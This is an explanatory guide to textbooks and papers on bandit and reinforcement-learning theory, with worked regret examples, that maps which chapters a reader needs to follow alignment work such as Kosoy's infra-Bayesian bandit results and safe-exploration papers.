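# Textbooks, monographs and courses for learning bandit and reinforcement-learning theory

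## What bandit and reinforcement-learning theory is, and why alignment papers use it

Bandit theory and reinforcement-learning theory are related branches of mathematics, between statistics and computer science. Both study an agent that must act while still learning what its actions do. A typical theorem describes how much reward such an agent loses compared with one that knew what its actions do from the start. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, state their results as theorems of this kind, so readers need the vocabulary to understand them.

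### Three levers

An agent stands at a machine with three levers. Each pull pays 1 or 0. Lever 1 pays with probability 0.9, lever 2 with probability 0.5 and lever 3 with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know these numbers. It pulls one lever per round, sees what that lever paid, and learns nothing about what the other two would have paid. This is a bandit problem, a repeated choice among actions ("arms") in which the learner sees only the outcome of the action it took. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. William Thompson posed the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind, where finding out which drug is worse means giving it to some patients.

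*Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, defines the formal terms. A history is the record of actions and rewards so far. A policy maps each history to the next action, and an environment maps each history that ends in an action to a reward. Both the policy and the environment may be random. The horizon is the number of rounds, $N$. The learner knows only that its environment belongs to some set, the hypothesis class (the book's term is "environment class"). For the levers, a natural hypothesis class is the set of all machines whose three levers each have a fixed payoff probability.

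Regret is the reward a chosen benchmark would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. The benchmark here is an agent that pulls the best lever in every round. Write $\mu_a$ for the payoff probability of lever $a$ and $X_t$ for the payoff in round $t$. The expected regret over $N$ rounds is then

$$R_N = N \max_a \mu_a - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{N} X_t\right],$$

where the expectation averages over the luck of the payoffs and any randomness in the policy. Take $N = 100$ and an agent that picks a lever uniformly at random each time. The benchmark earns 90 on average. The agent earns $100 \times (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3)/3 \approx 56.7$, so its regret is about 33.3.

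A slightly better agent tries each lever once and then stays for good with one that paid, breaking ties at random. It settles on levers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.60, 0.26 and 0.15. Its regret is about 19.5 over 100 rounds and about 191 over 1,000. Regret grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, $N$, because an agent that has settled on the wrong lever loses reward, on average, in every later round. Theorists want sublinear regret, where $R_N/N$ shrinks to zero. To get it, the agent must keep testing levers that look inferior without testing them too often. Lattimore and Szepesvári state in their first chapter that, for machines of this type, the worst-case regret of any policy grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{N}$, and that some policies achieve that rate.

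The constants in a regret bound matter as well as the rate. With payoffs of 0 or 1, regret over $N$ rounds cannot exceed $N$, so a bound of $10\sqrt{N}$ is vacuous (it rules nothing out) until $N$ exceeds 100.

### Stochastic, adversarial and Bayesian settings

The levers above are a stochastic bandit because each has its own fixed distribution of payoffs, which earlier pulls don't affect. In the adversarial setting, rewards may instead follow any pattern, as long as they are bounded and whoever sets them doesn't know the learner's actions.

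No learner can hope to match the best sequence of pulls in general, so adversarial theorems usually take the best single lever as the benchmark. Suppose lever 1 pays in every odd round, lever 2 in every even round, and lever 3 never. Over 100 rounds, the best sequence earns 100, the best single lever earns 50, and the uniform agent earns 33.3. The agent's regret is 66.7 against the best sequence and 16.7 against the best single lever, so a regret figure is close to meaningless without a named benchmark.

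In the Bayesian setting, the learner starts with a prior, a probability for each environment in the hypothesis class, and the theorem bounds regret averaged over that prior. Suppose the agent knows that the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 but not which lever has which, and gives each of the six arrangements probability 1/6. An agent that always pulls lever 1 has regret 0 in two arrangements, 40 in two and 60 in two, for an average of 33.3. The uniform agent has regret 33.3 in all six, so its average is the same. The two agents therefore have equal Bayesian regret, although their worst-case regrets are 60 and 33.3.

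### What a Markov decision process adds

In a bandit problem, an action does not change which actions are available later or their rewards, so the learner never has to plan ahead. A Markov decision process (MDP) removes that restriction by adding a state that actions can change. The next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose that a pull of lever 1 jams the machine for one round, during which no lever pays, and that the jam then clears. The machine now has two states, working and jammed. An agent that looks one round ahead pulls lever 1 whenever the machine works, because 0.9 beats 0.5, and collects about 45 in 100 rounds. An agent that sticks to lever 2 collects 50. The best policy does slightly better still, at 50.4: it pulls lever 2 for 99 rounds and lever 1 in the last, when there is no later round left to lose. Reinforcement-learning theory covers problems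 of this sort, where the agent has to learn the consequences of its actions and plan around them. (Had the jam been permanent, the jammed state would be a trap, a situation from which no later action can recover the lost reward.)

Alignment texts often use an infinite horizon and multiply the reward in round $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. A factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of roughly 100 rounds, and a long horizon corresponds to $\gamma$ close to 1.

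### Realizability

Stochastic and Bayesian guarantees usually assume realizability, which means that the true environment belongs to the hypothesis class. This assumption fails when a learner that considers only machines with fixed payoff probabilities plays the machine that jams.

The harm done by a violated assumption depends on the case. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay, gives the example of a learner that predicts coin flips. The learner assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely, so after $h$ heads in $n$ flips it gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. If the flips strictly alternate, the prediction settles at 1/2, which is wrong but tolerable. Suppose instead that the flips come in blocks of doubling length, with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips the learner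 gives heads a probability of 0.67, and eight tails follow. After 31 flips it gives heads 0.67 again, and 32 tails follow, and the error keeps recurring however much data the learner sees.

In a podcast interview, Vanessa Kosoy, the alignment researcher whose work accounts for much of the demand for this mathematics, gave a general reason to expect that none of an agent's hypotheses will fully describe the real world (Filan, 2021). An agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent. The world contains the agent and much else, so it is more complex than any of the hypotheses. Other agents make the problem worse, because an agent that could perfectly predict someone who is predicting it would have a perfect model of itself.

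A commenter on the essay doubted that complexity is to blame. In the commenter's example, a learner must find out which of two functions labels graphs. One returns the size of the largest set of mutually connected points, and the other returns the size of the largest set with no connections between its points. Both are infeasible to compute on large graphs, but the learner can tell them apart by submitting a graph of $n$ points that are all connected to each other, which the first function labels $n$ and the second labels 1. A reply accepted the example but called such cases contrived, arguing that it is very implausible that anyone could write down a hypothesis class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right, though it is a judgement rather than a theorem. The example also shows less than it appears to, because a learner that has identified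 the function still cannot compute its values on hard graphs, and an agent usually needs those values to act.

In the essay's most pointed example, a predictor chooses which of two yes-no questions to ask Bob, a Bayesian who thinks yes and no are equally likely for each. Bob wins $1.10 if he answers correctly and loses $1 if he doesn't, so he expects to gain 5 cents and accepts the bet. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the predictor can pick one he gets wrong. His true expectation is $0.25 \times 1.10 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.475$, a loss of about 48 cents a round. To avoid this loss, Bob would have to give up the ordinary assumption that his answer has no influence on the truth.

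### What the alignment theorems are for

AISI's *Learning Theory*, a page in the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that learning theory is relevant to present systems because a model can do well on the objective it was trained on and still act unsafely in a different setting. The most systematic attempt to treat such worries mathematically is the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy's programme for basing AI alignment on theorems about learning agents. Her overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), compares the hoped-for theory with cryptography. A proof that a design is aligned would hold within a mathematical model, but the model's assumptions might not hold in the actual system, just as a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user who chooses a birthday as a password.

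Kosoy's results take the form of regret bounds because Kosoy counts an agent as having learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. An agent therefore learns which environment it is in when its behaviour approaches the optimum for that environment, whichever it is, so that its average regret goes to zero in each. The rate of the bound gives the time this takes, which matters if an AI is supposed to learn human values from limited evidence. Kosoy wants the guarantee for each environment separately because there is only one universe to do well in. The agent that always pulls lever 1 has a respectable average across the six arrangements but does badly in four of them. A regret bound applies only to the reward function used to define the regret. If that function doesn't match what people want, an agent with low regret competently pursues the wrong goal, so the agenda also has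 to explain how the agent gets the right one.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is the agenda's main answer to the failure of realizability. Each hypothesis becomes a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions that expresses uncertainty without choosing one distribution. (A convex set contains every mixture of its members, and a closed set contains its own boundary.) For a single coin, a credal set is an interval, such as a probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.45. For an endless string of bits, one credal set contains all distributions on which every even-numbered bit is zero. It leaves the odd-numbered bits open, even to patterns that no computer could generate. The agent can learn that such a partial description is true without a full model of the world. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set.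 In the betting game, for any bet, the predictor might choose the question in a way that makes the expected payoff negative. Refusing has an expected payoff of zero, so an infra-Bayesian agent refuses.

Changing the hypothesis also changes the benchmark, which becomes the best expected result the agent can guarantee. Suppose the agent knows that lever 2 pays with probability 0.5 and lever 3 with probability 0.3, but knows only that lever 1 pays with some probability between 0.4 and 0.9. The best guaranteed result over 100 rounds is an expected 50 payouts, from lever 2, so an agent that always pulls lever 2 has no regret against that benchmark. If lever 1 pays with probability 0.9, the same agent has an ordinary regret of 40 (90 − 50). Infra-Bayesian bounds therefore hold in environments the agent cannot fully describe, but the guarantee is weaker there.

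Credal sets come from an older field called imprecise probability, and researchers outside Kosoy's group also use them in learning theory. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses them to model data whose distribution shifts between training and deployment. Kosoy's alignment programme is small and unfinished. Her undated funding application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists a team of two, herself and Appel, and in her 2023 overview she wrote that most of the work was still ahead. The sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* does extend the use of credal sets from single choices to MDPs, where a credal set governs each change of state, and it covers the known regret bounds for that case.

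### Three levels of reading, four books

How much of this mathematics a reader needs depends on whether they want to follow a theorem, check it or extend it. Following a theorem means understanding its definitions and statement. Someone who follows a $\sqrt{N}$ bound for the levers, for example, can name its benchmark and hypothesis class and can tell at what horizon it stops being vacuous. Checking a theorem means verifying its proof, including the awkward step where the agent's own choices determine which data it gets. Extending a theorem means proving a new variant, for instance after replacing the fixed payoff probabilities with intervals. Kosoy's *learning theoretic agenda reading list* is for people who want to understand the agenda or contribute to it, which covers all three aims.

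Four texts cover most of the standard material.

- Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning: From Theory to Algorithms* (the learning-theory text) treats prediction from data, and explains when a hypothesis class is small enough to learn and how many examples that takes.
- Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* (the bandit text) develops regret bounds for stochastic, adversarial and Bayesian bandits, and reaches reinforcement learning only in its last chapter.
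- *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*, by Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun (the RL monograph), proves how much experience an agent needs in order to act well in an MDP.
- Foster and Rakhlin's *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (the decision-making notes) puts bandits and MDPs into one framework, built around a single number, the decision-estimation coefficient, that measures how much regret a learner must accept while it gathers the information that separates the models in its class.

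## What the alignment papers require the reader to know

Few readers of alignment research need to read all four texts from cover to cover. To find the chapters they need, readers can list the results cited in the papers they want to read and look up where the texts prove them. A reader who wants to check a paper's proof must be able to check the results it relies on, but following a result is enough if the paper mentions it only for comparison. Authors also use tools that they take for granted and don't cite, so it is worth skimming the papers' proofs for those too.

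### Bandits with credal sets

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) replaces each arm's fixed payoff distribution with a fixed credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. In each round the agent picks an arm, and nature draws the outcome from a distribution in that arm's set. Nature can choose a different distribution each time and can base the choice on everything the agent has done. The agent knows the hypothesis class, which is the set of possible assignments of credal sets to arms, but not which assignment is true. The work is a master's thesis supervised by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who co-wrote the learning-theory text.

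The benchmark is again the best result that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true assignment. Write $H(x)$ for the credal set of arm $x$ and $r_n$ for the reward in round $n$. The expected regret over $N$ rounds is

$$R_N = N \max_x \min_{\zeta \in H(x)} \mathbb{E}_{\zeta}[r] \;-\; \min_{\nu}\, \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\right],$$

where $\nu$ ranges over all the ways in which nature can choose distributions from the sets. If every set contains a single distribution, nature has no choice to make, and the formula reduces to the ordinary regret of a stochastic bandit.

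In Kosoy's main example, an agent sets a city's traffic lights each day, and its reward is minus the time that drivers spend waiting at red. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or the cinema on separate roads, each of which crosses a third road at a junction. The expected total number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the third road are fixed but unknown. But the split between beach and cinema can change from day to day for reasons nobody can model.

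Suppose there are 0.9 units of leisure traffic and 0.1 units on the third road, and every light must last at least 20 seconds. If all lights last exactly 20 seconds, Kosoy's formula gives a waiting cost of 5.5 however the leisure traffic splits between the beach and the cinema. A 40-second green for beach drivers lowers the cost to 4.8 on days when everyone goes to the beach, but raises it to 6.3 when everyone goes to the cinema, so its guarantee is worse. The lowest cost the agent can guarantee is about 5.4, which it gets by giving leisure drivers 27 seconds of green at both junctions. An agent that learns to do this has no further regret, even if another setting would have been better on some days.

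Neither classical theory covers the example. Stochastic bandit theory assumes that the split follows a fixed distribution. Adversarial bandit theory allows the split to change, but with infinitely many arms (here, all possible light durations) it assumes that the reward varies in a regular way with the arm. That may not hold here, because drivers might change their habits abruptly once a red light exceeds some length.

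### The theorems that the thesis cites

Kosoy first reviews classical bandits and cites four theorems by number from the bandit text, entry 15 of the bibliography. Payoffs in the review run from −1 to 1, and the benchmark is the best single arm.

- Theorem 7.2 is a minimax bound for UCB (upper confidence bound), the rule of taking the action whose plausible reward is highest. With $k$ arms, regret is at most $8\sqrt{kN \ln N} + 3k$.
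- Theorem 7.1 is a gap-dependent bound for the same rule, $16k \ln N / g + 3k$, where $g$ is the difference in expected reward between the best and next-best arm.
- Theorem 9.1 removes the logarithm from the minimax bound by changing the algorithm slightly, which leaves a rate of $\sqrt{kN}$.
- Theorem 27.3 is about adversarial linear bandits. The arms are points in a space of $D$ dimensions, and the reward is a linear function of the arm, but the function can change every round. For $N \geq D/2$, regret is at most $2D\sqrt{3N(\ln(2N/D) + 1)}$.

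The rest of the review draws on two other sources. A survey by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi gives the matching lower bound, which is that any policy has a regret of at least $\sqrt{kN}/10$ on some machine. For stochastic linear bandits, where the linear function stays the same, Kosoy takes an upper bound of $D\sqrt{3072\,N(\ln N)^3} + 2$ from a 2008 paper by Dani, Hayes and Kakade.

The constants in these bounds differ enormously. Regret cannot exceed $2N$ here, so with $D = 2$ the adversarial bound stops being vacuous after 62 rounds and the stochastic one after about 13.6 million. This doesn't mean the stochastic problem is harder, because researchers proving such bounds usually care about the rate and let the constants grow.

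None of the four numbered theorems appears in Kosoy's outline of the main proof. They show what a good bound looks like in the classical settings, and following them is enough for that purpose. The proof for UCB is still worth checking, because Kosoy's algorithm has the same structure and the classical proof is much shorter.

### Optimism with credal sets

The algorithm, imprecise UCB (IUCB), keeps a set of hypotheses that are still compatible with the data. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm many times in a row. It then compares the average outcome with what each hypothesis allows, discards the hypotheses that are too far off, and repeats the process with the rest.

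A single outcome carries little information, since nature may have picked any distribution in the arm's set, but the average over many plays is more useful. In every round the expected outcome satisfies the conditions that the true hypothesis imposes, so the average comes close to satisfying them too. Kosoy proves this with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far an average can be from its expected value even when each draw depends on earlier ones. If the average also fits the optimistic hypothesis, the agent has received about as much reward as that hypothesis guarantees, which is at least the benchmark. Otherwise, the agent has lost some reward but can discard the hypothesis.

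The rest of the proof is geometry. Kosoy represents hypotheses as points in a space of $D_Z$ dimensions and shows that a cut of the required depth removes at least $1/e^2$, or 13.5%, of the volume of the surviving region. Five such cuts more than halve it. By John's ellipsoid theorem, a convex region of small enough volume must be thin in some direction. The proof can then treat the region as if it had one dimension fewer, and repeat the argument. The result is a regret bound of

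$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{R}{S}\, D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6} \sqrt{N} + D_Z^2\, C\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms, $D_W$ is the number of linear conditions that a hypothesis imposes on the expected outcome, and $C$ is the range of the reward. $R$ behaves like the condition number of a matrix. $S$ is the sine of an angle, and it is small when the outcomes a hypothesis allows only graze the edge of the space of all outcomes. Kosoy also proves lower bounds which show that a bound of this type cannot do without $D_Z$, $R$ or $S$.

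The theorem applies only to credal sets defined by linear equations. This excludes a lever known only to pay with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, if the agent sees only the payoff, because an interval is defined by inequalities. An adversarial algorithm can handle this case when there are three levers, but the restriction matters more with infinitely many. Kosoy considers one family of hypotheses in a space of dimension $D$ and derives a lower bound that, as the equations approach inequalities, grows as $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. The exponent is 0.8 for $D = 11$ and approaches 1 as $D$ grows, so no $\sqrt{N}$ bound can hold for such families in general.

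### From single distributions to convex sets in the DEC

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, drop the restriction to equations. In their framework, a model can assign any credal set over observations to each action, and it is true if the environment always stays within those sets. An environment can therefore have several true models. For example, a lever that pays with probability 0.8 fits both the model "at least 0.5" and the model "at least 0.7". The hypothesis class has to contain a true model, but that model can be a very partial description of the environment, which makes this a much weaker form of realizability.

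Regret is again the shortfall from the maximin value, the best worst-case expected reward under the model. An agent with low regret for every model in the class must do at least about as well as the best guarantee that any true model gives. For the lever, that guarantee is 0.7, though the agent may well earn more. Appel and Kosoy don't use the best action in hindsight as the benchmark because earlier work on robust MDPs, which are MDPs with credal sets, had found cases in which regret against that benchmark must grow exponentially with episode length.

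Their theory extends the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), the number at the centre of the decision-making notes. Foster, Kakade, Qian and Rakhlin introduced the DEC in 2021, together with an algorithm called Estimations to Decisions (E2D). Foster, Golowich and Han tightened the theory in 2023. Appel and Kosoy keep its overall plan, in which one component estimates the environment from past data and another uses the estimate to choose an action. Their main theorem bounds the regret of E2D over $T$ rounds by

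$$2T \cdot \mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon}(\mathcal{H}) + \alpha(T, \delta) + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta(T,\delta)/T}.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the hypothesis class, $\beta$ limits the estimator's total inaccuracy, $\alpha$ limits how much it overestimates rewards, and $\delta$ is the probability that these limits fail.

A reader who knows the classical DEC will recognise most of this, but the distance between models is new. Suppose a lever's estimated chance of paying is exactly 0.8, and a model allows any chance of at least 0.7. The estimate is consistent with the model, so the distance from estimate to model should be zero. The distance from model to estimate should be positive, because the model also allows a lever that always pays. Appel and Kosoy therefore use a one-way version of the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. In this example,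 it is 0 from estimate to model and about 0.32 from model to estimate.

The term $\alpha$ is also new. In the classical theory an accurate estimator cannot overestimate rewards by much, but with convex sets it can. If the lever's reward is 0.8 and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9, the prediction counts as perfectly accurate under the model "at least 0.7", yet it is too high in every round. The algorithm therefore uses an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each model is a bettor that profits when it is true and the market's prediction contradicts it. An additional bettor, a pessimist, profits when the market overestimates rewards. The algorithm sets the prediction so that the bettors' total wealth cannot grow. No bettor can then keep winning, which limits both inaccuracy and overestimation.

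Appel and Kosoy also change the DEC. The 2023 algorithm used a version restricted to models close to the current estimate, and for convex sets they could not show a regret guarantee for models further away. Their "fuzzy" DEC gives distant models less weight instead of excluding them. The lower bounds are looser than the classical ones. For example, if the fuzzy DEC shrinks as $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, then, ignoring estimation error, the upper bound on regret grows as $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound only as $T^{1/2}$. If a good enough estimator exists, the two bounds together still determine which classes allow regret to grow as a power of $T$ below 1.

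Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to the linear bandits of the thesis, where the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space falls from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$. They also apply it to robust MDPs with finitely many states and actions, where regret grows as $T^{1/2}$ instead of $T^{2/3}$, with $T$ the number of episodes. To follow the second application, a reader needs to understand episodes, policies and transition probabilities, which the RL monograph covers.

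Neither work addresses how long the computations take. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) does so for bandits with credal sets. It compares these robust bandits with smoothed online learning, in which an adversary may choose only distributions that don't concentrate on a few points. Those distributions also form a credal set, but the learner knows it in advance, while a robust-bandit learner has to discover it. Earlier work showed that smoothing makes online learning as easy as learning from a fixed distribution. To follow the comparison, a reader needs the learning-theory text on both kinds of learning.

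### An implemented agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements an infra-Bayesian agent and tests it on small stateless problems. When all the uncertainty was ordinary probability, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one, as it should.

In another test, one arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees a reward probability of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best arm in the true environment, so this agent can lose up to 0.3 a round (0.7 − 0.4), while an agent that always pulls the first arm can lose up to 0.5 (0.8 − 0.3). They therefore concede that regret remains linear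 in their experiments. The same agent has no regret against Kosoy's maximin benchmark. The comparison also favors the infra-Bayesian agent, because the Bayesian agents had priors that put all their weight on one corner of the permitted range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

A test with catastrophes is more informative. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the arm with the higher reward probability also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The published figures are consistent with a 1% chance per pull, which would make each pull of that arm add 9.6 to expected regret. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, equivalent to one pull of the dangerous arm. So did a greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior.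 A greedy Bayesian agent whose prior gave risky worlds a probability of only 1% had a median regret of 610. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Caution therefore helps when the prior badly underestimates the risk, but it adds considerable regret when most worlds are safe.

The paper also tests the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 dollars in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. A second, transparent box always holds 1 dollar. If the predictor's accuracy is $\alpha$, taking only the opaque box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11 - 10\alpha$. These are equal at $\alpha = 0.55$, and the agent correctly switched there. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so the experiment tests its decision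 rule and not learning.

The paper requires much less regret theory than the two before it. A reader should know Bayesian updating and Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. The harder part is the infra-Bayesian update rule, which none of the four texts contains. The agent's beliefs consist of pairs, each containing a scaled probability distribution and a number called the offset. When an observation rules out some histories, the rule adds their expected reward to the offset. For instance, if a fair coin lands heads, and tails would have led to an expected reward of 0.8, the offset grows by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 before rescaling. Keeping this value stops the agent from abandoning a plan it judged best before the coin landed.

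### Safety papers from another group

All the papers so far use credal sets, so a list based on them might not suit other safety work. Many regret theorems assume that the agent can try everything, but this assumption fails when a mistake is irreversible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, 2025) let the agent consult a mentor and transfer what it learns between similar states. They prove that both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the horizon in MDPs with irreversible changes and infinitely many states. The proof uses three successive reductions under standard assumptions from online learning, the theory of prediction when data arrive one at a time and follow no fixed distribution.

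*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. Optimism is the wrong principle here because the agent can lose more in a single test of a promising action than it could ever win back. Plaut's algorithm acts only on inputs that resemble familiar ones, and its regret is sublinear if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore, and Plaut proves that sublinear regret is impossible. The regret bound also grows exponentially with the number of features that describe an input, just as a grid with ten cells per feature has 1,000 cells for three features and ten billion for ten.

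These papers use online learning and the standard definitions of regret, MDPs and contextual bandits (bandits in which the agent sees some information before it acts). Credal sets and the DEC are not prominent in them, and optimistic algorithms appear mainly for contrast. Online learning is therefore a higher priority than the DEC for a reader with general safety interests.

### Kosoy's own list

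Kosoy's reading list for the learning-theoretic agenda has more than twenty entries, from computational complexity to category theory. She recommends part I and chapter 21 (on online learning) of the learning-theory text, parts II, III, V and VIII of the bandit text, and the RL monograph, without singling out chapters of the monograph. The list omits the decision-making notes but includes the 2023 paper by Foster, Golowich and Han that Appel and Kosoy extend. Kosoy warns that many entries may not be the best sources on their topics and that she hasn't read all of them in full. But she has also written that she uses the list with the researchers she mentors and keeps it more or less up to date, so it deserves more trust than the warning suggests.

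Most of these choices match what the papers use. Theorems 7.1, 7.2 and 9.1 are in part II of Lattimore and Szepesvári's bandit text, and stochastic linear bandits are in part V. But the list leaves out part VI, on adversarial linear bandits, which contains Theorem 27.3. This omission does little harm, because part III already introduces the adversarial setting. Kosoy also cites the theorem for comparison and doesn't describe its algorithm, because IUCB works differently.

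Leaving out part IV is more of a problem for anyone who wants to extend this work. The thesis and the paper by Appel and Kosoy both contain new lower bounds, and Lattimore and Szepesvári explain how to prove such bounds in part IV, which covers relative entropy in chapter 14 and minimax lower bounds in chapter 15. The list does cover relative entropy through a chapter of Cover and Thomas's information theory textbook. It also offers sections 1, 2 and 5 of the Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi survey as an alternative to the bandit text, but those sections don't include Theorem 3.4, the lower bound that Kosoy quotes.

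The list also includes lambda calculus, tree automata and category theory, which play no visible part in the main arguments of these papers. They may serve other parts of the agenda, but a reader who only wants the regret bounds can postpone them. Functional analysis and probability are harder to skip, because the thesis uses dual spaces and the topology of probability measures without explaining them.

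The levels in the table below are for a reader who wants to check the proofs in the thesis and in Appel and Kosoy's paper, and to follow the other papers. A reader who only wants to follow them all can replace "checking" with "following" throughout.

| Result needed | Paper that needs it | Text and chapter | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax and gap-dependent bounds for UCB (Theorems 7.2 and 7.1) | Kosoy | Bandit text, ch. 7 | Checking |
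| Minimax bound without the logarithm (Theorem 9.1) | Kosoy | Bandit text, ch. 9 | Following |
| Minimax lower bounds | Kosoy; Appel and Kosoy | Bandit text, ch. 14–15 | Checking |
| Confidence sets for stochastic linear bandits | Kosoy | Bandit text, ch. 19–20 | Checking |
| Regret bound for adversarial linear bandits (Theorem 27.3) | Kosoy | Bandit text, ch. 27 | Following |
| Azuma–Hoeffding inequality | Kosoy | RL monograph, appendix on concentration | Checking |
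| DEC and the E2D algorithm | Appel and Kosoy | Decision-making notes, ch. 4 and 6 | Checking |
| Covering numbers | Appel and Kosoy | Learning-theory text, ch. 27 | Checking |
| MDPs, policies and exploration with finitely many states | Appel and Kosoy | RL monograph, ch. 1 and 7 | Checking |
| Definitions of MDPs and policies | Plaut and colleagues; Aryal and colleagues | RL monograph, ch. 1 | Following |
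| Bayesian bandits and Thompson sampling | Aryal and colleagues | Bandit text, ch. 35–36 | Following |
| Online learning | Plaut and colleagues; *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* | Learning-theory text, ch. 21 | Following |
| Learning from a fixed distribution | *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* | Learning-theory text, part I | Following |
| Contextual bandits | Plaut | Bandit text, ch. 18 | Following |

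## Statistical learning theory from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) starts with a learner whose choices don't affect the data it gets, which makes the proofs simpler than they are for bandits. The learner receives labelled examples and picks a prediction rule from a set called the hypothesis class. The number of examples it needs depends on the size of this class, and part I explains how to measure that size. The other three texts rely on this idea, and the logarithm of the number of hypotheses appears in many of their bounds, but they spend much less time explaining where it comes from. Chapter 21, which Kosoy's list recommends along with part I, drops the assumption that the examples come from a fixed distribution, which brings the theory closer to the regret analysis used for bandits.

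### The formal learning model

In the book's running example, a newcomer to an island has to learn which papayas are tasty. Suppose each papaya has a softness score from 1 to 999 and the hypothesis class consists of 1,000 cutoff rules. Rule $k$ labels a papaya tasty if its score is at least $k$, so rule 1 labels every papaya tasty and rule 1,000 labels none.

The learner tastes $m$ papayas, drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. A rule's training error is the fraction of these papayas that it mislabels, and its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new one from the same distribution. The learner can compute only the training error, so the obvious strategy is to pick a rule that minimizes it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this empirical risk minimization (ERM).

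A class is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, some number of examples is enough to give the learner a true error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the distribution. This definition assumes realizability, meaning that some rule in the class is always right. The agnostic version drops that assumption and only requires an error within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best rule in the class.

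### The bound for a finite class

Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and suppose first that one of the 1,000 rules is always right. A single rule whose true error is above 0.1 labels a random papaya correctly with probability below 0.9, so it gets all $m$ papayas right with probability below $0.9^m$, which is at most $e^{-0.1m}$.

The next step is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. There are at most 1,000 bad rules, so the probability that any of them gets through the sample without a mistake is at most $1{,}000\,e^{-0.1m}$. This is no more than 0.05 if

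$$m \;\geq\; \frac{\ln(|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon} = \frac{\ln 20{,}000}{0.1} \approx 99.03,$$

so 100 examples are enough. ERM picks a rule with no mistakes on the sample, and with probability at least 95% no bad rule is among the candidates.

Without realizability, every rule may make mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates. This requires a concentration inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. For one fixed rule, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most $2e^{-2mt^2}$ that the training error and the true error differ by more than $t$. The union bound then gives a probability of at most $2{,}000\,e^{-2mt^2}$ that this happens for at least one of the 1,000 rules.

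Set $t = 0.05$, half the permitted error, and suppose that all training errors are within 0.05 of the true ones. The true error of the chosen rule is then at most its training error plus 0.05. Its training error is no higher than that of the best rule, which is at most the best rule's true error plus 0.05. The chosen rule is therefore within 0.1 of the best. The failure probability is at most 0.05 if

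$$m \;\geq\; \frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{2\ln 40{,}000}{0.01} \approx 2{,}119.3,$$

which means 2,120 examples. The two formulas are Corollaries 2.3 and 4.6 in the book, with the same constants. The property that all training errors are close to the true errors at once is uniform convergence, the subject of chapter 4.

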